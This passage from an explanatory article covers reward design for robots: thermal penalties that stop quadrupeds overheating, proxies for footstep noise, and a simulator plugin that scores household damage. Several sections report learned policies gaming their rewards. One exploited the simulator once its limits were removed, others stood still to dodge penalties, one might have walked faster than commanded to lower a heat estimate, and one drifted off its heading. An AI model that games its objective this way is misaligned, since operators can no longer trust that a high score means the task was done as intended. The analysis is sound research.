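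| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport on flat ground | Steps over the most-broken limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No power penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Limits as ordinary penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| No limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| No map of the terrain ahead | 1.4 | not measurable | 1.4% |

Without the power penalty, the robot bounded instead of trotting and used four times as much energy per metre, but it also mastered harder terrain. The penalty reduced performance on terrain much more for a robot that couldn't sense the ground ahead, because it couldn't see a step coming and save its effort for it. That robot covered too little distance for anyone to measure its efficiency.

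The fourth row is the most surprising, because this version had the same power penalty as the complete one yet used more energy than any other. Kordos and colleagues say that without limits the policy learned to exploit the simulator by using its joints in ways the real robot could not safely match. Penalizing a quantity in the objective doesn't guarantee a good result on it if the optimizer can settle on a poor solution elsewhere.

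Ordinary penalties for exceeding the limits worked fairly well, but only at one of the three weights the group tried. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Issa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a single policy handling the gait, joint movements and energy use is very sensitive to its reward design. The paper uses a fast policy for the joint movements and a slower one to adjust the gait to minimize the cost of transport.

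### Why efficient robots overheat

Long walks often end because a motor overheats while the battery still has charge. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) studied this on the Go2 in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. The robot shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's controller and no load, it shut down after about two hours of walking at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room. One remedy is better cooling. Ségas and colleagues mention that the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors. However, liquid cooling adds weight and cost and uses power.

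A penalty on mechanical power misses much of the heat. Most of the heat in these motors comes from the current in their windings, which heats them even when the joint is still. This heat grows with the square of the torque. By the group's measurements, a Go2 hip motor produces about 12 watts of heat when it holds 5 Nm without moving, and about 49 watts when it holds 10 Nm. Its mechanical power is zero in both cases because the joint speed is zero. A robot that walks in a crouch therefore heats its motors just by holding itself up.

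Directly penalizing the total heat from all the motors would still leave a problem. An invented example compares two gaits in a 30 °C room. Each motor eventually settles 2 °C above room temperature for every watt of heat it produces, and no heat passes between motors.

| Gait | Heat in each motor | Total heat | Final temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 12 motors at 10 W | 120 W | all at 50 °C |
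| Uneven | 11 motors at 5 W, one at 40 W | 95 W | eleven at 40 °C, one at 110 °C |

A penalty on the total favours the uneven gait. That gait shuts the robot down, because the robot stops when one motor overheats, even if the other eleven are cool.

Ségas and colleagues' baseline was a version of DreamWaQ, an established method for training four-legged robots to walk without cameras. Its reward already penalized joint power and uneven distribution of that power, but the real robot still overheated in 19 minutes with 5 kg on its back. In simulation, strengthening these two penalties worked less well than adding a penalty on squared torque.

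### Half a degree in twenty seconds

Adding motor temperature to the simulator and penalizing it fails because temperature changes slowly, like the tyre tread in the route-planner example.

The group's figures show how slowly the motors warm. Each motor needs 421 joules to warm by one degree. If a change of gait adds 10 watts of heat to one motor, the motor receives an extra 200 joules in 20 seconds, which warms it by 200/421, or a little under half a degree. If the robot keeps walking this way, the motor eventually settles about 20 degrees higher, so the 20-second episode contains about one fortieth of the eventual warming.

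Half a degree is a weak signal among the other things that change between episodes, such as the load and the terrain. Discounting means that longer episodes alone would not solve the problem. With the soccer robots' discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 actions a second, a penalty 20 seconds away counts for about 1/23,000 of its value. But a motor that loses half a watt for each degree above its surroundings needs about 14 minutes to get two thirds of the way to its final temperature. The robot's body, which has 43 times the heat capacity of one motor, heats up even more slowly and warms the motors as it does.

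Penalizing the rate of heating instead would give an immediate but misleading signal. As Ségas and colleagues point out, the same gait heats a cold motor quickly but doesn't heat one that is already near its final temperature. A bad gait would therefore look harmless in any episode that started with hot motors.

The solution was to penalize the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. At a fixed room temperature and speed, this temperature depends only on the gait, and it changes within one cycle of steps when the gait changes.

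### How the group predicted the final temperatures

To predict the final temperatures, the group built a thermal network, a set of objects that exchange heat at rates proportional to their differences in temperature. It has 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the robot's body. Each motor obeys the same balance:

heat capacity × rate of warming = heat produced − heat lost to the air − heat passed to neighbouring motors − heat passed to the body

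The heat has three sources. The largest is the windings, which produce heat in proportion to the square of the torque. At a given torque, this heat grows by about 0.4 per cent for each degree of warming, because copper's electrical resistance rises with temperature. Friction adds heat in proportion to the joint's speed, and the electronics add 1.9 watts even at rest. In the calf motors, 29 per cent of the winding heat goes straight into the body.

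The cooling terms depend on where a motor sits and how fast the robot moves. Hip motors lie deep in the body and lose heat to the air less than half as easily as thigh and calf motors. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, airflow increases the front motors' heat loss to the air by half. The increase is smaller for the rear motors because the front legs shelter them. Heat passes most easily between the calf and thigh motors of the same leg, which sit side by side.

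Temperature readings alone can't determine these constants, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and rate of heat loss would leave the predicted temperatures unchanged. The group therefore also measured the robot's electrical power. The resting robot drew 44 watts, but a fit to the temperatures alone had put this at 18 watts. They fitted the model to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot and tested it on 21 other runs, which included a second robot, loads of up to 10 kg and other gaits. The average error was below 1 °C.

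Motor heat is therefore recoverable, like the wear in the landing example, because the thermal network is a formula that predicts it from torque and joint speed. The formula holds for the conditions in which the group measured it, with the robots indoors and away from wind and direct sun.

### The penalty on the hottest motors

When a motor has reached its final temperature, its rate of warming is zero, so the left side of the balance disappears. For a single motor that loses heat only to the air, what remains is

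final temperature = room temperature + heat produced ÷ heat lost per degree.

For the whole robot, it leaves 13 linear equations with 13 unknown temperatures, which a computer solves in microseconds. During training, the program did the following for every simulated robot at every step:

1. It averaged each joint's squared torque and speed over roughly the last second. Faster variations don't matter, because the motors' heat capacity smooths them out.
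2. It put these averages into the 13 equations, with the room at 30 °C, and solved for the final temperatures.
3. It rescaled the twelve motor temperatures so that 40 °C or less became 0 and 80 °C became 1. Higher temperatures gave values above 1.
4. It combined the twelve values x₁ to x₁₂ into one number, ((x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰)/12)^(1/20), multiplied this by 0.2 and subtracted the result from the reward.

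The twentieth power makes the largest value dominate. In the even gait above, all twelve motors settle at 50 °C, so each value is 0.25, as is the combined number. In the uneven gait, eleven values are 0 and the hot motor's is 1.75, which gives about 1.55. An ordinary average would give 0.25 for the even gait and 0.15 for the uneven one, so it would favour the gait that shuts the robot down.

A maximum would also have identified the hot motor, but it would inform the optimizer about only one motor at a time. With the twentieth power, two or three motors at nearly equal temperatures all affect the penalty. Ségas and colleagues also considered penalizing the variance between motors but rejected it because a policy can reduce the variance by heating the cool ones.

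They added the new term only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the simulated robots could already cross the terrains. They also removed DreamWaQ's two power terms and its target for body height. The robot learned to stand tall without that target, because straighter legs need less torque at the calf joints to support its weight.

### Why the formula uses the commanded speed

The thermal network uses the robot's speed to calculate cooling from airflow. The group fitted and tested the model with the measured speed, but used the commanded speed in the reward "to prevent reward hacking".

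They don't describe the hack, but it follows from the cooling term. When the robot moves faster, the model removes more heat and predicts lower temperatures. With the measured speed in the formula, the policy could have reduced its penalty by walking faster than commanded. At 1.3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the front motors lose about 6 per cent more heat to the air. A robot commanded to stand still would have gained more by pacing about, since the airflow at 1 m/s increases cooling by half. The description doesn't mention averaging the speed, so the full speed of a brief lurch might have counted for as long as it lasted.

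Some of this cooling would have been real, but the policy would have achieved it by departing from the commanded speed. Training would have favored this wherever the gain exceeded the penalty for the wrong speed. The policy can't influence the commanded speed, so it can reduce the predicted temperatures only through the torques and joint speeds.

The substitution opens a smaller gap in the other direction, because the formula overestimates cooling when the robot moves slower than commanded. The reward for matching the commanded speed discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

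### Nineteen minutes and 174 minutes

The group tested the baseline and the new policy on a real Go2 carrying a 5 kg load at 1 m/s on flat ground. With the baseline, the robot walked in a crouch and shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the new policy, it walked upright for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the cut-out temperature. The room temperature favoured the baseline, at 22 °C compared with 26 °C for the new policy.

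The new policy was also more efficient, drawing 142 watts compared with the baseline's 244. At 244 watts the same battery would have lasted about 100 minutes, so the baseline could have walked about 80 minutes longer if it hadn't overheated. The rest of the difference in walking time comes from the new policy's lower power consumption.

These are single runs, and DreamWaQ is a weak opponent in this contest because nothing in its reward depends directly on heat. The group therefore also trained a strengthened baseline, to which they added a penalty on squared torque. They made this penalty as large as they could without preventing the robot from learning to walk on every terrain. The table shows the hottest final temperature that the model predicts for each policy in simulation, with a 5 kg load and a 30 °C room:

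| Policy | Hottest motor, predicted |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
| Strengthened baseline | 80 °C |
| New policy, weight 0.2 | 72 °C |
| New policy, weight 0.3 | 67 °C |

Most of the improvement, 51 of the 59 degrees, came from the simple torque penalty, which requires no thermal network. At a weight of 0.1, the new term did worse than the torque penalty. The strengthened baseline's 80 °C is also below the cut-out, so it too might have kept the robot running until the battery was empty, but Ségas and colleagues don't report an endurance run with it. With the load, their policy ran 4.6 °C hotter in reality than in simulation, and the same difference would put the strengthened baseline at about 85 °C, almost at the limit. The thermal network seems to have added a safety margin of several degrees, which matters most with a heavy load or in a hot room.

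The new policy, which used less torque, was slightly worse on stairs. In simulation, at the most difficult settings, its speed error on stairs was 18 to 19 per cent larger than the baseline's, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. The strengthened baseline lost about as much, so the cause is probably the reduced torque rather than how the group calculated the penalty. On uphill slopes, the new policy ended up 20 per cent closer to where it should have been. Every policy completed at least 99.7 per cent of its trials without the robot tipping over or its body hitting the ground.

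Carrying no load on a real factory circuit with a steep staircase and ramps, the robot overheated after 25 laps (111 minutes) under the baseline. Under the new policy, it completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

### Policies that read the motor temperatures

Earlier in 2026, Qian, Wan and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology had tried the more direct approach of giving the policy the motor temperatures as an input. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, they added a thermal network of the Unitree A1 to their simulator and rewarded the policy for keeping every motor below 60 °C. They borrowed the form of the reward from work on Olaf, a robot version of an animated character.

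Their reward limits how fast a motor heats up. A motor may warm no faster than a constant times how far it is below 60 °C, so the permitted rate falls to zero as it approaches that temperature, and a motor above 60 °C has to cool. This gives the optimizer a signal within a 20-second episode, but the signal depends heavily on the starting temperature. The group therefore started many simulated robots close to 60 °C or above it, where the signal was strongest.

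With a 3 kg load, a policy trained without the heat reward stopped after about 7 minutes on the real robot, while the new one walked for more than 26 minutes until its battery was empty. The group tested outdoors and couldn't give both runs the same starting temperature. The new policy also walked in a cautious posture even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. It had the information it needed to behave differently when cool but had not learned to do so in training.

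Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two policies in a follow-up two months later, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They trained the first to cross difficult terrain without regard to heat, then froze it. The second, trained afterward, takes the motor temperatures as input and adds corrections to the first one's commands. A penalty on the size of the corrections keeps them small while the motors are cool, and the weight of the heat penalty rises steeply above about 50 °C.

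When they tried to teach a single policy both skills on difficult terrain, it ended up standing still, which avoids the heat penalty just as parking avoided the fixed wall penalty in Gran Turismo. They had to train its heat avoidance on nearly flat ground, and the robot using it then fell while going down stairs on a 650-metre outdoor route. With only the first policy, the robot overheated in about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. It finished the route in about 13 minutes when it used the two policies together, and every motor stayed below 50 °C.

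| Study | Robot and load | Without heat term | With heat term | Reported drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, 5 kg | 19 min | 174 min, battery empty | 18–19% more speed error on stairs |
| Qian and colleagues | A1, 3 kg | about 7 min | over 26 min, battery empty | cautious even when cool |
| Wan and colleagues | A1, 3 kg, mixed terrain | about 5 min | about 13 min, route finished | drifts off course when hot |

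The times don't rank the methods, because the robots, loads, temperature limits and routes differed.

The drift in the last row appeared in simulation, when robots started up a flight of stairs with their motors already at 58 °C. The corrections cut the share that overheated from about 70 per cent to below 10 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the robots wandered off the planned path. Wan and colleagues explain that the robot turns when a motor is heating quickly, because changing direction slows the heating. The reward helps to explain why it didn't turn back. It compares the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds with the commanded ones, all measured relative to the robot's own body, and has no term for the direction the robot ends up facing. Turning lowers the reward slightly while it lasts, but a robot that then walks at the right speed in the wrong direction receives no further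 penalty. Penalizing heat therefore led the policy to sacrifice heading, which the objective didn't include.

A policy that takes motor temperatures as input can in principle work the motors hard while they are cool and save effort later. The policy of Ségas and colleagues has no temperature input, so it walks the same way whether the motors are cold or hot. Its small loss on stairs remains even on walks too short to overheat a motor, but its behaviour doesn't change halfway up a staircase because a motor has become warm. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate program that would use the thermal network's predictions to adjust the commanded speed while the robot walks.

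## Footstep noise that the physics engine does not compute

Loud footsteps disturb the people in the room, but neither the usual walking reward nor the simulator includes those people's comfort. Operators soon find out that something is wrong when a robot overheats, because it stops walking, but a robot with loud footsteps keeps going.

A rigid-body engine does not compute sound. Real impacts make sound because the objects flex and vibrate, but the engine treats every part of the robot and the floor as an object that cannot bend. *Tactile Genesis* (2026), a study of simulated touch sensors, adds that stiff objects vibrate thousands of times a second, while a typical engine updates only a few hundred times. At 400 updates a second, a simulation cannot represent any vibration above 200 cycles a second, which is lower than middle C on a piano.

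Engineers can add sound to a simulation. *A Survey on World Models Grounded in Acoustic Physical Information* (2025) lists ThreeDWorld, a simulator that computes impact sounds from the objects' materials, shapes and collisions. In *The Sound of Simulation* (2025), a neural network generates the sound of pouring for a robot that trains in a physics engine. Six groups that wanted quieter walking robots used a simpler method, training them in Nvidia's Isaac simulators without sound and penalizing a movement or force that they expected to accompany noise.

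### Foot speed as a stand-in for noise

Aibo is Sony's dog-shaped robot pet, and one of its owners' main complaints is that it walks too loudly. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki et al., 2025) uses the speed at which a foot hits the ground as a proxy for noise. A foot of mass m that lands at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv², and the impact turns some of this into sound. According to *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (Cao, Nie et al., 2025), a similar study of the four-legged Unitree Go1, the amplitude of an impact sound grows roughly with the square root of the energy, and so roughly in proportion to v. A sound level in decibels (dB) is 20 times the logarithm of the sound pressure relative to a reference, so halving the landing speed should make a footstep about 6 dB quieter.

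Watanabe and colleagues penalized the square of the contact speed, along with abrupt changes in the motion of the joints and body. They gave the contact penalty a weight of 5 while the robot learned to walk, then raised it to 25 once the robot followed speed commands well enough. They also let the policy adjust joint stiffness and gave it readings from switches in the feet. The trained policy loosened a leg just before it touched the ground, then stiffened the shoulder joint to carry the robot's weight.

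In simulation, the quiet policy scored lower on all three penalized quantities than a baseline policy without any of these additions:

| Average over 10 seconds | Baseline | Quiet policy |
|---|---|---|
| Foot contact velocity | 0.417 m/s | 0.123 m/s |
| Joint acceleration | 114.3 rad/s² | 76.7 rad/s² |
| Angular acceleration of the body | 57.2 rad/s² | 23.7 rad/s² |

The group then recorded the real robot with a microphone in the back of its head. At matching speeds, the quiet policy made less noise than the baseline and both of Sony's commercial controllers, one of which Sony had designed for quiet walking. This is good evidence that the whole package reduces noise, but weaker evidence for the role of contact velocity in particular, because all three quantities fell together and the group doesn't know how Sony's controllers work.

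### Why the robot stood still

When Watanabe and colleagues applied the full penalties from the start, either training failed to converge or aibo learned to stand still. Their reward formula helps explain this. Following the commanded forward and turning speeds perfectly earns 2 points per step. The penalty for a foot that lands at the baseline's 0.417 m/s is 25 × 0.417², or about 4.3 points, at a weight of 25, but only 0.9 at a weight of 5. An untrained robot incurs the penalty long before it can earn the reward. If it stands still when told to walk straight ahead at 0.3 m/s (an invented command), it incurs no footstep penalty and still earns about 1.2 points, because it gets full credit for not turning and partial credit for its forward speed.

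In Gran Turismo, squaring the speed in the wall penalty prevented this kind of failure because the car is slow early in training and incurs almost no penalty. Squaring doesn't help in the same way here, because an untrained robot's feet probably hit the ground hard even when it isn't moving forward. Once the robot can walk, it can lower its landing speed gradually, and at 0.123 m/s the heavier penalty is only about 0.4.

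Keeping the low weights throughout also avoided the problem, but reduced noise only about half as much. Removing the foot switches brought the problem back, even with two-stage training. The robot fell often when the penalties went up, and eventually stopped walking. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that without the switches it couldn't tell when to stiffen its legs. A robot may therefore need an extra sensor to learn to walk under a penalty strong enough to make it quiet.

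### What the noise had been buying

To test robustness, the group had aibo climb a half-metre slope within 20 seconds at increasing angles. The baseline policy, which was the loudest, climbed the steepest slope, at 7 degrees. The quietest policy was the least robust.

The policy probably learned to land hard because a stiff leg coming down fast supports the robot's weight sooner, which helps when the ground is unexpectedly high or low. The training simulation included random pushes and small bumps, so firm landings would have raised the score. If so, training rewarded the noisy landings rather than merely failing to penalize them, and the robot gained stability by making more noise for people in the room.

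Two of the group's other results complicate this explanation. A version with fixed joint stiffness was louder than the quiet policy but no better on slopes, so noise alone does not make a robot robust. When the group raised the maximum height of the training terrain from 1 cm to 3 cm, the policy became about as robust as the baseline and was still the third-quietest in the test, so much of the quiet policy's weakness seems to have come from training on nearly flat ground. Training with a wider range of floor friction also recovered some robustness, with little extra noise.

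### Estimating the force under a humanoid's feet

Penalizing foot speed often reduces agility and stability, according to Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *QuietWalk*. They instead penalized the force between foot and ground on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained a neural network to estimate the vertical force under each foot, because real force sensors are fragile and give noisy readings. The network uses the positions, speeds and accelerations of the robot's 29 joints over the previous 0.12 seconds.

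The network relies on the robot's equation of motion:

inertia × acceleration + velocity-dependent forces + gravity = motor effort + effect of the ground force

The model learns every term in the equation except the ground force, then solves for that force. Its training data came from real walking, with reference forces measured by pressure-sensing insoles. On recordings it had not seen, its typical error was about 14 newtons per foot. Without the requirement to satisfy the equation, the error was 106 newtons for the left foot and 79 for the right.

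Hu and colleagues then froze the network and used it in the simulator to estimate f_L and f_R, the forces under the left and right feet. They subtracted α(f_L² + f_R²) from the reward. This formula penalizes supporting the robot's weight as well as impacts. If the robot weighs W, f_L² + f_R² is W²/2 when it stands evenly on both feet and W² when it stands on one. Walking requires the robot to stand on one foot much of the time, so even a perfectly soft step is penalized more than standing still on both feet. They started with a small α and raised it gradually, much as the aibo group did.

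They tested the barefoot robot at 1.2 m/s on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat, and measured the noise in dBA, decibels weighted for the sensitivity of the human ear. Averaged over the four surfaces, the mean noise was 7.17 dB lower than with an ordinary learned policy (82.30 versus 89.47 dBA), and the peak was 4.98 dB lower (99.30 versus 104.28 dBA). Unitree's built-in controller was apparently quieter still, by 4.17 dB in the mean and 2.34 dB in the peak. The group had not calibrated its recording equipment for absolute levels, so only the differences are meaningful.

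### Floors and shoes

The robot's shoes and the floor affected the noise more than the penalty did. Hu and colleagues also tested the quiet policy with the robot wearing skate shoes, sneakers and high heels. High heels on wood were almost 20 dB louder than sneakers on the yoga mat. That difference is nearly three times the reduction the penalty achieved in the barefoot tests.

During training, the simulator modelled only the shape and mass of the shoes. A cushioned sole and a hard one of the same shape and mass were therefore identical, so training could not teach the robot to step more gently in the hard one. The landing-speed example had the same problem with carpet and concrete.

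In *QuietPaw*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) computed a score from contact force and landing speed, and trained a Unitree Go2 policy to keep it below a limit that the user can change while the robot walks. (Their printed formula gives harder landings a lower score, presumably through a misprint, since their plot shows the opposite.) On the real robot, tightening the limit reduced the noise on both rubber and wood, although wood was louder. The user can see the floor and knows whether anyone is asleep, and so can set the limit using information that the simulator lacks. However, the limit isn't calibrated in decibels, and the same limit allows more noise on a hard floor.

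Strict limits also reduce speed. In simulation on even ground, policies trained separately for each limit kept close to their limits but missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.66 m/s. The single adjustable policy missed it by 0.30 m/s but exceeded the limits more.

Cao and colleagues gave their Go1 policy a similar setting, from 0 to 1. At 1 it averaged 64.8 dBA on wood, carpet and tiles, compared with 72.6 dBA for DreamWaQ, which Ségas and colleagues used as their baseline for overheating. At 0, where the noise term has no weight, the policy averaged 68.9 dBA, so nearly half of the improvement appeared even at the setting with no noise penalty. The network had to learn every setting at once, so perhaps some of the quieter walking it learned at higher settings carried over to 0.

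### Olaf's footsteps and neck

*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes Disney's robot version of the snowman from *Frozen*, which is 89 cm tall, with a heavy head on a slim neck and a fabric costume over its motors. Harsh footsteps made the character less believable, and early versions often overheated in the neck, so the robot needed penalties for both noise and heat.

To reduce footstep noise, the group penalized the square of the change in each foot's vertical speed from one simulation timestep to the next. A foot that slows from 0.4 m/s to a stop in one timestep adds 0.16 to the penalty. If it slows evenly over four timesteps, it adds 4 × 0.1², or 0.04, so the penalty favours a gradual landing. The group capped the penalty because the physics engine can produce huge jumps in speed when objects touch, which would destabilize training. Above the cap, landing harder adds nothing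 to the penalty.

On the real robot, this term reduced the mean sound level by 13.5 dB over a five-minute run. Because the penalty applies to every change in vertical speed, including those that make no sound, it also smoothed out a small dip in the animators' reference motion that occurs mid-step, while the foot is in the air.

For heat, Müller and colleagues had a formula for the temperature itself. They fitted it to 20 minutes of recordings:

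rate of warming = 0.377 × torque² − 0.038 × (temperature − 43.94 °C)

On a separate ten-minute run, its average error was 1.87 °C. The reward limits the neck motor's warming rate to 0.312 times the motor's distance below 80 °C, a form of limit that Qian and colleagues later borrowed. The group chose 0.312 so that even a motor above 80 °C could cool as fast as the reward requires. At 85 °C, the highest temperature used in training, a motor exerting no torque cools by 0.038 × 41.06, or 1.56 degrees per unit of time, which equals the required rate of 0.312 × 5.

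Without the heat reward, the motor that tilts Olaf's head reached 100 °C within 40 seconds while Olaf looked upward, and the group stopped the test. With the reward, Olaf repeated the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the final minute. The policy followed the animation closely while the motor was cool, then moved the head closer to level as the motor warmed.

The simulated variables determine the temperature of Olaf's neck better than they determine footstep noise. Torque and time nearly determine the temperature, so the group could write a reward with a limit in degrees and check the predictions against a thermometer. Foot motion determines noise only for a particular foot, floor and listener. None of the six groups fitted a formula that converts foot motion into decibels, so none could train a robot to stay below a chosen sound level. Their penalties can make a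 robot quieter, but someone has to measure the sound to know by how much.

### When force and noise come apart

The G1 has since become quieter with pressure-sensing insoles that it wears while walking. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TactileStep*, gave the policy the insole readings and penalized downward foot speed just before contact, then high force and rapid increases in force at landing. They compared the robot with one trained for difficult terrain without these additions. The last column is a calculation of how much quieter the landings would have been if sound pressure had simply followed the measured force:

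| Terrain | Fall in landing force | Fall in peak noise | Fall in noise expected from force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, down | 4% | 30.1 dB | 0.4 dB |
| Flat ground | 5% | 24.1 dB | 0.4 dB |
| Slope | 21% | 13.5 dB | 2.0 dB |
| Stairs, up | 30% | 29.0 dB | 3.1 dB |
| Platform, down | 34% | 14.9 dB | 3.6 dB |
| Platform, up | 49% | 27.1 dB | 5.8 dB |

Wang and colleagues take the agreement between force and sound as confirmation of softer landings. Both fall on every terrain, but the size of one reduction is a poor predictor of the size of the other. The largest reduction in noise came with the smallest reduction in force.

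One plausible reason is that a sudden blow makes more high-pitched sound than a gradual push with the same peak force. Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why hard soles are loud. Their force estimator takes 50 readings a second, so an impact lasting a few milliseconds could fall between two readings. The penalties on foot speed and on rapid increases in force probably accounted for much of the noise reduction in the newer study, although the group didn't test them separately.

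In simulation, the quieter robot also used 29 per cent more energy on flat ground and about 40 per cent more on stairs. Watanabe and colleagues note that policies trained to save energy don't become quiet as a by-product. A designer who wants a quiet, efficient robot therefore has to include both noise and energy use in the objective.

### What the microphones could not pick up

Foot speed and ground force do not account for the noise a robot makes without moving its feet. Cao and colleagues measured about 55 dBA from the Go1 standing still with its fan running, and in tests by Wang and colleagues, the G1's fan kept the background at 55 to 60 dB. Fan noise matters more as footsteps get quieter. The proxies also do not measure pitch, although Cao and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people felt less discomfort around robots with quieter, higher-pitched sounds.

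Most of the measurements were taken close to the source. Aibo's microphone was about 10 cm from its feet, the two G1 groups attached theirs to the robot's legs, and the Go1 and Go2 carried theirs on their bodies. Measuring at close range is sensible for comparing two policies because it keeps other noises out, but it doesn't establish what a person hears across the room or in the room below. Cao and colleagues argue that listeners would hear much less, since sound in air falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance. But walls reflect sound, and a floor can carry an impact directly to the ceiling underneath. The weighting for human hearing also discounts low frequencies, so a policy that turns a sharp click into a dull thud could improve its score at the robot's feet without helping the neighbours downstairs as much.

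The Go1 averaged 68.25 dBA on a 92-metre indoor walk, which Cao and colleagues note is below the 70 dBA considered safe for human hearing. But they had proposed the robot for hospitals, where a sound too quiet to damage hearing can still wake patients.

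## Household robots scored on the task and not on the breakage

A robot working in a kitchen can disturb people with its footsteps, crush an egg, or knock a wine bottle off a shelf. Researchers train and test such robots in household simulators with furnished rooms and everyday objects. Two widely used simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, count a run as a success if the robot reaches the goal, such as an open door or a box on a shelf. Neither records what the robot broke on the way.

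*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of damage to two robot simulators. Its plugin, DamageSim, converts forces, temperatures and contact with water into damage to each object, and its benchmark, OopsieBench, uses the plugin to test robots on 32 household tasks. Neither simulator modelled breakage, but both computed the contact forces that cause it without scoring them, so a formula could estimate breakage from those forces.

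Some older household simulators limited force. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) penalized collisions and ended an attempt to pick something up if the collision force exceeded 5,000 newtons, but set no limit for opening a fridge. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) added a cumulative limit of 10,000 newtons for opening and closing things. Five thousand newtons is the weight of about half a tonne, so a limit like this may stop a robot from ramming furniture but won't stop it from crushing an egg.

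### A health value for every object

DamageSim gives each rigid part of an object a health value of 100 and subtracts damage at every step of the simulation. An object's health is that of its worst part, so a cabinet with one ruined drawer counts as ruined. The robot has a health value too.

To calculate mechanical damage, the plugin splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It then adds up the sizes of the components of each kind, F∥ and F⊥. When a glass hits the floor, the force that stops it counts towards F∥. When two fingers squeeze an egg that isn't accelerating in the direction of the squeeze, the two forces cancel out as far as motion is concerned, but DamageSim adds their sizes, so the squeeze counts towards F⊥. The damage in one step follows from

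load = α × F∥ + β × F⊥

damage = Λ × (load − threshold), or zero if the load is below the threshold.

The constants α and β determine how much impacts and steady pressure matter for a particular object, and Λ determines how fast its health falls above the threshold.

Heat and water cause damage the same way. A laptop tolerates temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and loses 0.1 points per step for each degree outside that range. It tolerates contact with 20 simulated water particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional particle, so 40 particles destroy it in a single step.

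Engineers can show the health values to a human operator, end a run when an object's health reaches zero, or set a limit on total damage. They can also put the damage into the objective:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

where w is a weight that they choose.

### The same grip on an egg and a pan

The published parameter tables don't include an egg or a pan, so the figures in this example are invented. A gripper presses on the object with 10 newtons from each side, so F⊥ is 20 and F∥ is zero. With α and β both set to 1, the load is 20.

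| | Egg | Pan |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15 | 200 |
| Health lost per newton above the threshold | 4 | 1 |
| Damage per step | 20 | 0 |
| Health after three steps | 40 | 100 |

Suppose that lifting the object earns 5 points and that w is 0.1. Three steps of this grip reduce the egg's health by 60 points, which subtracts 6 from the reward and leaves −1. Lifting the pan earns the full 5. A grip of 7 newtons from each side produces a load of 14, so the robot can lift the egg without damaging it and also earn 5. Without the damage term, all three lifts earn 5.

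Some of the real parameters make health nearly all-or-nothing. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and loses 100 points for each newton above it, so one newton over the threshold destroys an undamaged glass. Steady pressure counts half as much as an impact, so the glass would survive the 20-newton squeeze but not a 20-newton blow. A box of crackers has a threshold of 200, and impacts count for only a tenth of their force.

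The printed formula doesn't include the length of a simulation step. If the code follows it, halving the step length would double the damage from a steady squeeze, because the plugin would subtract the same amount twice as often. An engineer who changes the step length would then have to adjust the damage rates too.

### What the demonstrators could not see

Balaji and colleagues first used DamageSim for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations rather than maximize a reward. Human operators controlled the simulated robot in five tasks: shelving a cereal box, lifting an egg, adding firewood to a lit fireplace, pouring water near a laptop and wiping a countertop. The operators saw live health bars during half of the demonstrations, when damaged objects could also turn red, and only ordinary video during the rest.

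The group trained policies on different selections of these demonstrations and gave each policy 30 attempts per task. An attempt counted as safe if the robot completed the task and the health of every tracked object stayed above 95. On Wipe Countertop, a policy trained on all the demonstrations completed the task in every attempt, but only 35 per cent of its attempts were safe.

In that task, only the robot has a health value, so scratching the counter carries no penalty. The expected damage is to the robot, from pressing too hard on the counter. With the published parameters, a robot part under a steady load of 80 newtons loses 2 points per step, so its health drops below 95 after three steps.

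Policies trained only on demonstrations made with the health display were much safer but completed slightly fewer tasks. Filtering the pooled demonstrations had a similar effect, whether the group removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95 or only the moments just before damage occurred. The filtered policy for the cereal box tended to push a paper bag aside to make room, while a policy trained without the health display pushed towards the glass bottles.

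The policies learned by copying people, so no optimizer was exploiting a gap in the score. Those people couldn't feel how hard the arm was pressing or see that a bottle had fallen behind the furniture. A quantity missing from the simulator can therefore affect a policy through its training data, even when the policy is trained without a reward.

### Trials on a real arm

The group then copied policies for shelving the cereal box and pouring water onto a real Franka Panda arm, with ten trials per task for each method:

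| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without the health display | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Filtered demonstrations | 75% | 65% | 15% |

That is 15 unsafe trials out of 20 compared with 3 out of 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the result comes from one robot arm and two tasks, and the arm's policy received the objects' positions directly instead of having to find them in camera images. (On the project page, Balaji and colleagues describe the less safe policy as trained on all the data, which contradicts the paper.)

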